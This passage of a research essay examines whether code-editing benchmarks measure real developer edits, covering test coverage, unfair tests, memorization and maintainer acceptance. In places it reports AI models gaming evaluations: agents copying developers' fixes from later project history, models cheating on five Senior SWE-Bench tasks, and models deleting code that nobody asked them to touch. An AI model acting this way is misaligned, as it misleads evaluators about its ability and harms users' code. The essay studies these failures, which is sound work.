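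But these people were using general chatbots, 25 in all, rather than a coding assistant, and had to paste in any code they wanted to change. Edit requests are likely to be more common in an editor, where someone can highlight a few lines and type "simplify this". The figure also counts whole conversations, not single requests, and some of the edits are much broader than a function-level edit, such as translating a program into Python. The 19% shows that people were already asking chatbots to edit code in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how often professional developers do so, and it doesn't measure how many of the edits stay within one function.

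Google has better data on professional use. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studied a feature of the company's internal editor that changes highlighted code on request. Over four weeks in early 2025, the median user invoked it 24 times, slightly more than once per working day. These developers thus requested edits regularly, but the requests were few compared with the number of changes a programmer makes in a day.

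The request was often only one step in the edit. When developers did something else to the same code within ten minutes of accepting a result, the next action was deleting in 33% of cases, typing in 29% and asking the tool again in 12%. These percentages exclude edits that developers accepted and didn't touch again, so they don't show how often the tool got it right the first time. Benchmarks with one request and one answer omit this follow-up work.

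People also edit the model's code by hand. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) recorded 53,600 edits that 1,141 developers made to code completions, the suggestions an assistant makes while someone types. The code was in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Of these edits, 56% changed what the code does, 14% improved its quality, 10% adjusted details such as names and values, and 9% removed the suggestion.

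The figure of 53,600 overstates the number of separate changes. The extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second, and the researchers dropped any version saved within ten seconds of the previous one, so a five-minute change could count several times. The edits belong to 5,831 completions, with a median of four saved versions each and a maximum of 424, so a few long pieces of work strongly affect the 56%.

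Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. In 36% of cases, less than 5% of the final code was the developer's own addition. This partly supports Frequency, because small local changes to recent code are clearly common. But many of these changes are smaller than a function, and nobody writes instructions for them. The completions also came from models of 2024 and early 2025, and better ones may need different corrections.

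### From single edits to whole tasks

By late 2026, many developers no longer wrote most of their code. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer committed. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Over the full eight months, 41% of sessions were vibe coding. In 34%, the developer and the agent both wrote code, and in 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs.

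These developers chose to install a tool that publishes their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. They are early adopters, so the trend among all developers could be slower. People who joined the dataset in summer may also have differed from those who joined in February.

Developers can still direct the work step by step when the agent writes all the code. Sessions had about 13 prompts on average, and in Claude Code the agent typically worked for only about 20 seconds before the user's next turn. Nine turns in ten took less than a minute and a half. Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. A user who types "no, keep the old error message" is asking for something very like an instructed edit.

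Data from Cursor (2026), which sells an AI code editor, suggests that developers are making larger changes at a time. Since the first week of January, AI edits per developer had nearly tripled, and the median pull request had more than doubled in size. Cursor has a commercial interest in reporting such growth, and the first week of January is an odd baseline because many people are on holiday. Still, if the typical pull request has doubled in size, fewer pull requests will consist of one changed function, even as the total number of small edits rises.

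The word "everyday" therefore covers three activities that used to be much the same. A developer may edit a function by hand, ask for an edit to a function, or ask for a result and let an agent edit whatever functions need changing. An agent given the complaint about downloads would still edit `parse_duration` and the settings screen, but the developer would not have asked for those two function-level edits. Such edits could be common in agents' work but uncommon in what people ask for.

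This changes which benchmark tasks are realistic. An agent that has investigated a problem has identified the cause and the callers before it edits anything, so its edit resembles one made from a detailed instruction. CanItEdit's descriptive instructions may now be closer to everyday practice than its lazy ones. Terse requests are still a good test of tools that people use directly in the editor, but the developers in *SWE-chat* get a shrinking share of their code that way.

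### How closely the benchmarks match these edits

Even if single-function edits are very common, the ones in the benchmarks may be unrepresentative of the edits developers make. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined this in April 2026 for CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. They started with 180 benchmarks from an existing survey and looked for tests of general code editing with instructions written by people. Only these two met all their conditions.

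They compared the benchmarks with three outside sources. GitHub's yearly report gives the popularity of programming languages. The AIDev dataset sorts pull requests by people and by agents into types such as features, fixes and documentation. For the subject matter of the code, they used *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which served 4.5 million code completions to developers in their own editors and classified what those developers were working on.

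Over 90% of the problems in the two benchmarks are in Python, which accounts for perhaps 20% to 30% of real development activity. Neither benchmark contains any TypeScript, which has overtaken Python as the language with the most contributors on GitHub. Several removed-function benchmarks, including DevEval and REPOCOD, have the same limitation.

The subject matter is skewed as well:

| Subject | Copilot Arena | EDIT-Bench | CanItEdit |
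|---|---|---|---|
| Backend (servers and databases) | 26% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 20% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Data processing | 15% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| AI and machine learning | 7% | 36.1% | 12.4% |
| Games | 3% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Algorithm design makes up 68.6% of CanItEdit, compared with 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. Much of CanItEdit therefore resembles the algorithmic puzzles that editing benchmarks were supposed to improve on. The excess of machine learning in EDIT-Bench is more accidental, because eleven of its 108 core problems come from the same code for loading captioned photographs. In a set this small, one persistent user can noticeably change the mix of problems.

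Both benchmarks consist mostly of new features and bug fixes, which make up 79% of EDIT-Bench and 86% of CanItEdit. Neither has any edits to documentation, build scripts or automated checks, or any routine maintenance. These four types account for 31.4% of people's pull requests and 19.8% of agents'. (The audit's abstract also lists testing as absent, but its detailed results count two testing problems in each benchmark.)

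This last gap is reasonable in a test of function-level editing, because a new paragraph in a manual or a changed setting in a build script usually isn't an edit to a function. The 31.4% is better evidence about Frequency, because it shows that nearly a third of pull requests are mainly about something else. Some omissions do affect Likeness, though, such as the requests for comments that *EDIT-Bench* removed.

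### How good are the comparison figures?

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge that their three sources are proxies for editing in practice. Copilot Arena recorded completions, which developers receive without asking, rather than instructed edits. AIDev covers pull requests, which can contain many edits of different types. GitHub's report counts contributors and repositories, but a language can be popular without people often asking an assistant for help with it. A language model also did the sorting into subjects and types.

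The raw data behind *EDIT-Bench* allows a more direct comparison of programming languages, because it consists of instructed edits that real users requested. In that data, 43% of the code was in Python, 21% in JavaScript or TypeScript, 18% in PHP and 7% in HTML. By this measure, Python's share in the benchmark is about twice what it should be, whereas the audit's sources suggest three or four times.

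Keeping only Python and JavaScript from the raw data would have left about two-thirds Python and one-third JavaScript, but the finished benchmark is 90% Python, so the rest of the JavaScript must have dropped out in later filtering. The designers mention that JavaScript projects were especially hard to set up, so the benchmark most likely over-represents code that is easy to run.

A removed-function task wouldn't resemble a developer's edit even if the two matched perfectly in language and subject. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 commits in which existing functions began to call a new one. The new function added logic in 65% of them and took over code from existing functions in the other 35%. In both cases the developers wrote the function and changed its callers together, whereas a removed-function task starts with the callers already written.

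### Does a test have to resemble the job?

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't need to copy a job to predict performance in it. For example, if models that edit Python well also edit TypeScript well, leaving out TypeScript does little harm.

This is right in principle, and simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let s be a model's success rate in a subject, b the subject's share of the benchmark, and w its share of real work. The benchmark then misstates the everyday success rate by

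sum over all subjects of (b − w) × s

If s is the same in every subject, the sum is zero and the skew doesn't matter. Suppose instead that two models differ in how well they handle web work (frontend and backend together), which makes up 24.1% of EDIT-Bench and 46% of Copilot Arena.

| | Success on web work | Success on the rest | Score with EDIT-Bench's mix | Score with Copilot Arena's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
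| Model A | 50% | 70% | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| Model B | 60% | 62% | 61.5% | 61.1% |

Model A leads by almost four points on the benchmark but is slightly behind in everyday use. The defenders therefore need evidence that models rank in much the same order across subjects and languages.

Chi and colleagues provide some evidence, but it supports only part of the reply. They showed developers pairs of completions from ten models and recorded which one each person chose. One model's win rate over another changed by more than 16.6 percentage points between Python and other languages for 3 of the 45 pairs of models, and between web work and algorithm design for 14.

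Chance could account for a few of these shifts. If the 11,604 votes were spread evenly, each pair of models would have about 46 votes on algorithm design and 119 on web work. The difference between a pair's win rates on the two subjects would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a shift of 16.6 would occur by chance in roughly one pair in 18, or two or three of the 45 pairs. That is close to the result for languages and far below the result for subjects. The concentration on Python may therefore matter less than the auditors fear, at least for comparing models, but the shortage of web work is a serious problem. However, the votes were on completions from older models, and people can prefer code that later turns out to be wrong.

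The ranking of the ten models based on the same votes had almost no correlation with their rankings on three established coding benchmarks, with coefficients between −0.15 and 0.10. With only ten models, coefficients this low are compatible with a moderate real correlation, and none of the three benchmarks tests function-level edits in real projects. Still, the result means that anyone who claims a convenient test will rank models as developers would needs to provide evidence.

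A direct check would run the same models on a random sample of real edit requests, including the TypeScript, the web pages and the dull one-line changes, and compare the ranking with the benchmark's. EDIT-Bench's own results aren't enough for this, because it has only 11 frontend problems, and a success rate on 11 problems has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Its designers could do part of the check by using their users' votes to test whether the models that score best on the 108 problems were also the ones people chose on the requests that were filtered out.

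## What passing the tests proves

Passing the tests can support three claims about an edit: it does what was requested, it doesn't break what worked before, and the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes go in) would accept it. The correctness premise, that an edit is right if it passes the tests, needs at least the first two claims to be true. A pass is good evidence that the edit does what was requested and weaker evidence that it preserves existing behaviour. It is poor evidence that maintainers would accept the edit, since in one study they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed.

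### How thoroughly the tests check the new behaviour

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during its tests. In the correct edit to the duration parser, the test that checks for 5,400 from "1h30m" runs 9 of the 11 statements in the function's body, or 82%, and misses only the two that raise errors. In the faulty edit, which left out days, the same test runs every statement and passes. Coverage is 100% despite the fault, because the fault is missing code and a coverage tool counts only code that exists.

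Mutation testing is a stricter check. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original. Here are four mutants of the correct edit, with the two tests from the first section:

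| Change to the correct edit | "1h30m" test | Backup test | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total +=` becomes `total =` | fails | passes | yes |
| The line `number = ""` disappears | fails | fails | yes |
| An unknown character gives 0 instead of an error | passes | passes | no |
| `if number or not text` becomes `if number` | passes | passes | no |

The mutation score is 50%. The third mutant is the fault that gives the network client a time limit of zero when a user writes "auto". A test checking that "auto" raises a ValueError would kill this mutant and bring the score to 75%.

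Weak tests have distorted scores before. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur report that Liu, Xia and colleagues strengthened HumanEval's tests in 2023, which lowered the scores of several leading models by 19.3% to 28.9% and changed their ranking. A later study found that the tests in widely used code benchmarks missed about one planted fault in eight (a mutation score of 87.7%), despite high statement coverage. HumanEval should be easy to test well, because each puzzle's statement contains all its requirements and there is no surrounding project that a solution could break.

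Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited the two benchmarks for instructed edits by running every test suite and recording which lines it executed. CanItEdit has a median of 13 tests per problem, and they typically run the whole file. EDIT-Bench has a median of 4, and 14 of its 108 core problems have only one. Its designers published no reference answers, so the auditors used model answers that had passed, which let them measure 91 problems. In those problems, the tests ran a median of 85.7% and a mean of 64.9% of the edited lines. In 11 of them, the tests ran none of the edited lines.

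The tests check the request better than those figures suggest. In 39 problems, the tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. But in 35 of these, the designers had chosen another way to check the edit, such as searching the source text, looking only at the final result, or replacing much of the program with stand-ins. The audit classed the other four suites as inadequate. In one, the tests check for a fill setting that the old code already had and never run the new colouring logic. The true number of inadequate suites may be higher, because a language model sorted the 39 cases and the auditors checked by hand only those it had labelled inadequate.

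### Tests that reject good answers

A test that searches the source code for specific text can fail a correct edit that is written another way. One EDIT-Bench request is about logging errors, and a model used the method that Python's developers recommend. Its edit failed because the test checks for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`.

All 40 models in the original study failed the same 15 problems. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur read the 12 best models' answers to these problems and concluded that the benchmark was at fault in 11 of them. One test is written as if 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² equaled 5. The sum is 7, and seven models failed because they correctly returned False. Another problem needs an instruction file that the test environment never copies into the right folder. In one of the four fair problems, ten of the 12 models rewrote a program's functions to run asynchronously (so that other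 work can continue while they wait) but left in a web request that blocks everything until it finishes.

Eleven of the 108 problems are impossible, so the highest possible score is 90%. Removing them would raise Claude Sonnet 4's score from 66.7% to 74.2% but leave the ranking unchanged, since every model failed them. But the auditors looked for this kind of fault only in problems that no model had solved. A problem whose tests reject some correct answers and accept others would look like an ordinary hard problem, and it could change the ranking.

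Of the benchmark's 108 problems, 31 (29%) share a codebase with at least one other, including three that use the same stock-trading program. In CanItEdit, only 6 of 105 problems share a codebase with another. If the benchmark's setup is wrong for a shared codebase, several problems could fail together.

Benchmarks for issue resolution have had more trouble with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro before Dan and colleagues repaired them. An automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken, while a separate panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). Most of the faults make good answers fail, for example by requiring details that the instructions leave out. Tests that let incomplete answers pass were the main problem in 4.1%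 of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

### Damage outside the requested change

EDIT-Bench's tests run a median of 40% of the whole file, so in a typical problem a model could damage more than half of the code without any test running the damaged part. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur report that 59% of the 39 low-coverage test suites would not detect changes outside the edited region. That is 23 problems, about a quarter of those they could measure.

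One task is to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests only count these layers. A model that added them correctly but also changed the size of the filters in the existing layers would pass, even though the user would now have a different network.

Models do make unrequested changes of this sort. When asked to add a method called `save_table` in another problem, five of the 12 best models also deleted the existing `print_table`. The tests caught the deletion in this case.

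*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) directly measured how many wrong answers pass the tests in issue resolution. It examined patches that three AI tools of the time had produced for SWE-bench Verified, whose grader runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

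A program called PatchDiff looks for errors that none of the developers' tests would reveal by comparing an AI patch with the developer's. It finds functions that lead to the changed code and asks a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches that had passed.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand, because a patch can behave differently from the developer's without being wrong. They judged 22 of them (28.6%) to be certainly incorrect. In 27.3% of the 77, the difference arose because the AI patch changed more behaviour than the developer's had. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by just over 6 points. The estimate rests on only those 22 incorrect patches. It also excludes doubtful cases, so the true share could well be higher.

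Their main example is small enough to be a function-level edit. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user tried to create the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off. With evaluation off, the expression for a number's imaginary part always counted as true, even when the number had none. The developer changed the condition to test whether the imaginary part was zero, while the AI tool skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The tool's patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let users create points with coordinates that really were imaginary.

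Wrong passes and wrong failures push a score in opposite directions. If s is the observed score, w the share of passing answers that are wrong, and r the share of failing answers that are right, then

true score = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)r

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66.7% on EDIT-Bench. Nobody has measured how often EDIT-Bench passes a wrong edit, so this example uses the 11% from SWE-bench for w, the share of passes that are wrong. If the model would have solved all 11 faulty problems under fair tests, then r, the share of failures that should have been passes, is 11/36, or 31%. The true score would be 69.5%, less than 3 points from the observed one, even though the tests would have given the wrong verdict on more than one problem in six. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an average can be nearly right while a single pass is still poor evidence that a particular edit is correct.

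### Larger edits to other models' code

A model can preserve a function's behaviour and still change far more of the code than the request calls for. Tests rarely reveal this because changes such as renaming a variable don't affect what the code does, but a reviewer still has to read every changed line. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Olmo3 7B renamed `tmp_dir` to `td` without being asked, in a function that Qwen3.5 had written.

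In their CROCODIL study of September 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested whether models make larger edits to code that a different model wrote. The tasks were the single-function changes that they had split out of pull requests, all from projects in the programming language Rust. The study had three steps:

1. Each of five models wrote its own version of every old function, without seeing the developer's. If the draft failed the tests, one copy of the model compared it with the developer's code and described the mistake in words. A second copy, which never saw that code, made the repair.
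2. They discarded versions that overlapped with the developer's text by more than half, since the model might have remembered it. They also discarded versions that already passed the tests for the new behaviour.
3. Every model then made the pull request's change to every remaining version, including its own.

They measured an edit's size by its Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the old text into the new one. Comments and formatting didn't count. For each task, they rescaled the distance d so that the smallest of the five models' edits scored 0 and the largest scored 1:

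size = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

| Editing model | Its own code | The other four models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The first four are open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 14 of the 16 comparisons between a model's own code and another's, the edits to the other model's code were larger. The two exceptions both involve Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits of all. Seven of the 14 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

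Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, did not follow the pattern. Its edits to three of the other four models' code were slightly smaller than its edits to its own. Zhong and colleagues have no explanation for this. They didn't test larger closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus, so the models most developers use may not show the effect.

The study is better evidence that the edits differ in size than that they contain unnecessary changes. The distances include edits that failed the tests, and a wrong edit can be large for reasons unrelated to style. The set of tasks also differs by author, from 68 tasks for Olmo3 7B to 549 for Qwen3.5. Rescaling within each task reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

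Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B to make smaller edits. They rewarded each attempt with the product of a size factor and a test factor:

size factor = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)

test factor = 0.2b + 0.4p_old + 0.4p_new

Here D is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1), and b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. p_old is the share of the old function's passed tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of its failed tests that now pass. The test factor thus gives equal weight to preserving old behaviour and adding new behaviour.

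Suppose the developer changed 60 characters on three lines:

| The model's edit | Size factor | Test factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and as large as the developer's | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Correct, with twice the characters and lines | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| No change, and the old function still compiles | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Under this rule, leaving the function alone can earn more than a correct but sprawling edit. That may be part of the reason why the trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks. (In most of those tasks the old function didn't compile alongside the rest of the pull request, and then doing nothing earns no reward.)

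Training more than halved the average size of the model's edits, from 0.45–0.54 to 0.15–0.24, depending on the function's source. Some of the reduction came from edits the trained model failed to make. On other models' code, when both the original and the trained model passed the tests, the edits shrank by 26% to 42%. The share of edits that passed all the tests rose on other models' code, for example from 12.4% to 20.9% on Haiku's, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on Olmo3 7B's own. Prompting for minimal changes didn't reliably make the edits smaller.

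The trained model also made some edits that were too small. When a pull request renamed an error type and a function had to adopt the new name, the model often kept the old one. A benchmark that penalised every extra changed line could encourage the same mistake.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took nearly all of the pull requests from patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The developers' own fixes for the same issues changed about 17 lines on average, so many of the tasks were close in size to a function-level edit.

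Reviewers disagree, and projects change their standards over time, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points before it, and maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed. The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, but the gap is large with or without it.

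Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests had missed.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers worked without the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be narrower for the leading models of late 2026.

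Two newer benchmarks also score whether a change is acceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks graded on criteria from the projects' maintainers. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them, and an answer that fails any blocker scores zero. The other criteria affect only the size of the score. One check runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, and another limits which files and how many lines the model may change.

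Code can work and still fail review. In one C++ project, the task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, through which the program would print all its warnings. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The program's current output is the same either way, so no test of that output could distinguish this version from one the maintainer would accept. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line message would go there.

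Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements that a model should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar function, the model has to fix both. The Node.js developers who forgot to update `fs.read` would have failed such a criterion.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points below its score on version 1.1 |
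|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These are average scores, not the percentage of answers that were acceptable. Since an answer that passes every blocker can earn at most 100%, Claude Opus 5.5 must have passed every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding missed edge cases in the merged code.

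Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports results with and without the quality requirements, which makes it easier to see what they add. An answer first has to pass the tests. Two language models then compare it with an expert's solution and grade its quality and its fit with the project's conventions, and further checks look for bloat and apply criteria specific to the task. These are scores from the leaderboard in late November 2026:

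| Model | Passes the tests | Also passes the quality checks | Share of passes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon scores almost 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on the tests, but the two are level when the quality checks are counted too. Even for the best models, more than a third of the answers that pass the tests fail the quality checks.

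Small score differences between the leading models mean little. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, explains that the scores cover 95 of the 100 tasks because leading models had found ways to cheat on the other five. With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. In July, three models tied at 33 solved tasks each, but they had only 13 of those tasks in common. The judges are another source of doubt because they are language models grading other models' style, although Snorkel AI set the judges' thresholds by comparison with human reviewers.

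### Is a single function easier to test?

Much of this evidence comes from whole issues, but a single function is easier to test thoroughly. It has definite inputs and outputs, and a computer can run it on thousands of inputs in seconds.

The CROCODIL data supports this to some extent. The tests that Zhong and colleagues collected for each function ran a median of 94.5% of the lines in the developer's new version, a much larger share than EDIT-Bench's tests run of a whole file. But fewer than a third of their functions had usable tests, so the figure describes only that minority. High coverage also didn't guarantee that the tests were relevant, and they had to discard some tasks because the tests didn't check the change at all.

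A benchmark designer can go further by comparing the new function's outputs with the old one's, as some removed-function benchmarks do. For an instructed edit, the comparison has to leave out inputs whose results should change. With the duration parser, both versions should return the same results for "90s", "7d" and "auto", and "1h30m" gets its own test. These checks would catch the faulty edit, including the version that adds days but still returns 0 for "auto". If the function only returned a value, and the two versions agreed on every input outside the request, the edit couldn't break anything that relied on those results. A test suite could hardly establish this for a change across ten functions.

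Somebody still has to decide which inputs the request covers. The old parser raises an error for "1h 30m", with a space, and the developer who asked for "1h30m" might or might not want that to work. The intended change can also break other code. Once the parser returns 93,600 seconds for "1d2h", a scheduler that had only received settings with a single number and unit might display the new one incorrectly, and comparing the old and new parsers would not reveal the error.

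EDIT-Bench has more realistic requests than CanItEdit but less thorough tests, because programmers had to write the tests afterwards for code they didn't know. For CanItEdit, the same people wrote the code, the request and the tests together, which made full coverage much easier, but most of the problems resemble puzzles.

Testing an edit on more inputs can't show whether a maintainer would accept it. METR's reviewers rejected patches for issues that the developers had fixed in about 17 lines. A function can return the right value for every input and still duplicate one of the project's helpers or follow none of its naming conventions. To detect such problems, a benchmark has to compare the code with the rest of the project, which currently requires a human reviewer or a language model acting as one.

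## Skill or memory of the original code

The Skill premise, that a model passes through ability and not recall, is most in doubt for removed-function tasks, where the model may reproduce a function it read in training. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it handles code it has never seen. Recent models clearly remember parts of many well-known benchmark tasks. How much their scores depend on this is less clear, but in one careful experiment, disguising the code lowered four models' scores by 6 to 14 percentage points.

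### How the answer leaks

Most of the functions deleted for these benchmarks come from public repositories, which are also a major source of training data. Other projects often copy such code, so a laboratory that excluded the original repository from its training data could still train on a copy of the function. The deleted body is sure to pass the tests, so a model that has memorized it only has to reproduce it, whereas memorized discussion of a bug still has to be turned into working code.

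The answer can reach a model in three ways. (Only a leak through training data is contamination in the strict sense.)

- **Training data.** The model read the function, or a copy of it, before the test.
- **The repository.** The answer, or something close to it, is still in the files that the model can search. If an old script has its own copy of `parse_duration`, an agent can find it and paste it in. The version history is a more obvious source, because it stores the function as it was before the designers deleted it.
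- **Later code.** The model sees code that developers wrote after the function, so they couldn't have used it when they wrote the function.

According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), models working on SWE-bench Verified looked up later project history that contained the developers' fix and copied the fix. In several other tasks, the issue text included the fix word for word and named the files to change.

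*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) covers 83 software-engineering benchmarks and reports low average rates of leaked samples: 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. But the average for program repair was 12.5%, and four of the ten most leaked benchmarks test code editing, while only one tests code generation. Instructed edits can be less likely to have leaked when they come from people's own work. EDIT-Bench, for example, uses code from users' editors and has no published reference answers.

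### Code from the future

If a test designer deletes an old function from the newest version of a project, the model can see everything developers have written since that function was added. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Developers added the target function in January 2019, but the search tool showed the model a similar function from September 2022. The model's answer was correct, perhaps only because it had an example that didn't exist when the original developer wrote the function.

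The newest version can also lack useful code. Developers deleted Django code that was very similar to another target function, from January 2015. The model never saw the deleted code and got the function wrong.

Zheng and colleagues measured the overall effect using 400 functions that developers had added in pull requests, half in Python and half in Java. They tested seven models, including GPT-4, on each repository as it was just before the function was added, and again on the newest version. Scores on the newest version were 10.0% to 61.1% higher in relative terms, so a model that solves 20% of the tasks on the earlier versions would appear to solve 22% to 32%.

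The rollback most affected functions that call code outside their own class. Success on them fell by 30.9% on average, compared with 14.0% for functions that depend only on their own class. One would expect this if later code, like the backup cleaner in the duration example, reveals how the function should work.

Rolling back a repository does not change what a model was trained on. The functions in *HumanEvo* come from public pull requests, so a model may have memorized them no matter how old the surrounding code is.

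### What models can recall without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the best result on popular projects outside SWE-bench, although its chart shows scores of up to 56%.

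In a second test, the models saw the file with the faulty functions removed and had to write them from the issue and the functions' names, without signatures or descriptions. Liang and colleagues split each answer into runs of five consecutive tokens and counted the share that also appeared in the developers' corrected code. These are the highest-scoring models on each test, leaving out issues that mention a file path or an import from the first column:

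| Tasks | o3 names a correct file | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 13.9% |

Overlap is a noisy sign of memory because programmers often write the same thing independently. For example, the line `for char in text:` in the correct duration parser is a run of five tokens. The difference between the rows matters more, and most of it is between the older SWE-bench tasks and newer issues from the same projects. Liang and colleagues also argue that models are overfitted to the 12 SWE-bench projects in general, but their figures support this less strongly because the last two rows are only 3 or 4 points apart.

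This is mildly reassuring for removed-function benchmarks. Many of the functions in the newer issues had probably been public for years, and only the fixes were new, yet Claude Opus 4 reproduced much less of them. Being in a public repository may therefore matter less than being in a famous benchmark whose solutions people discuss and republish. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the functions may also be harder to guess from the newer issues.

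In the third test, a model saw the code just before each place the developers had changed and had to continue it. In 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model, at least one continuation matched the developers' new code exactly. But some changes are only a line long, and without the same test on newer code there is no way to tell how many matches were good guesses rather than memory.

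OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has more direct evidence. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they hadn't been given. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked hints, so another model checked the strongest cases. OpenAI gives examples from every model it tested but doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models remembered.

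Memory of the original code helps most when the tests are unfair, such as when they require details missing from the task description. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Once models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, a higher score on such a benchmark may mostly reflect better memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark for that reason.

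### Disguising the repository

A model may remember an answer that it could also have worked out. To find out how much scores depend on familiarity, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed how SWE-bench Verified's repositories look without changing what the code does. They made four kinds of change, each aimed at a different kind of memory. The examples apply them to the duration parser:

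| Change | Example | Memory that it makes less useful |
|---|---|---|
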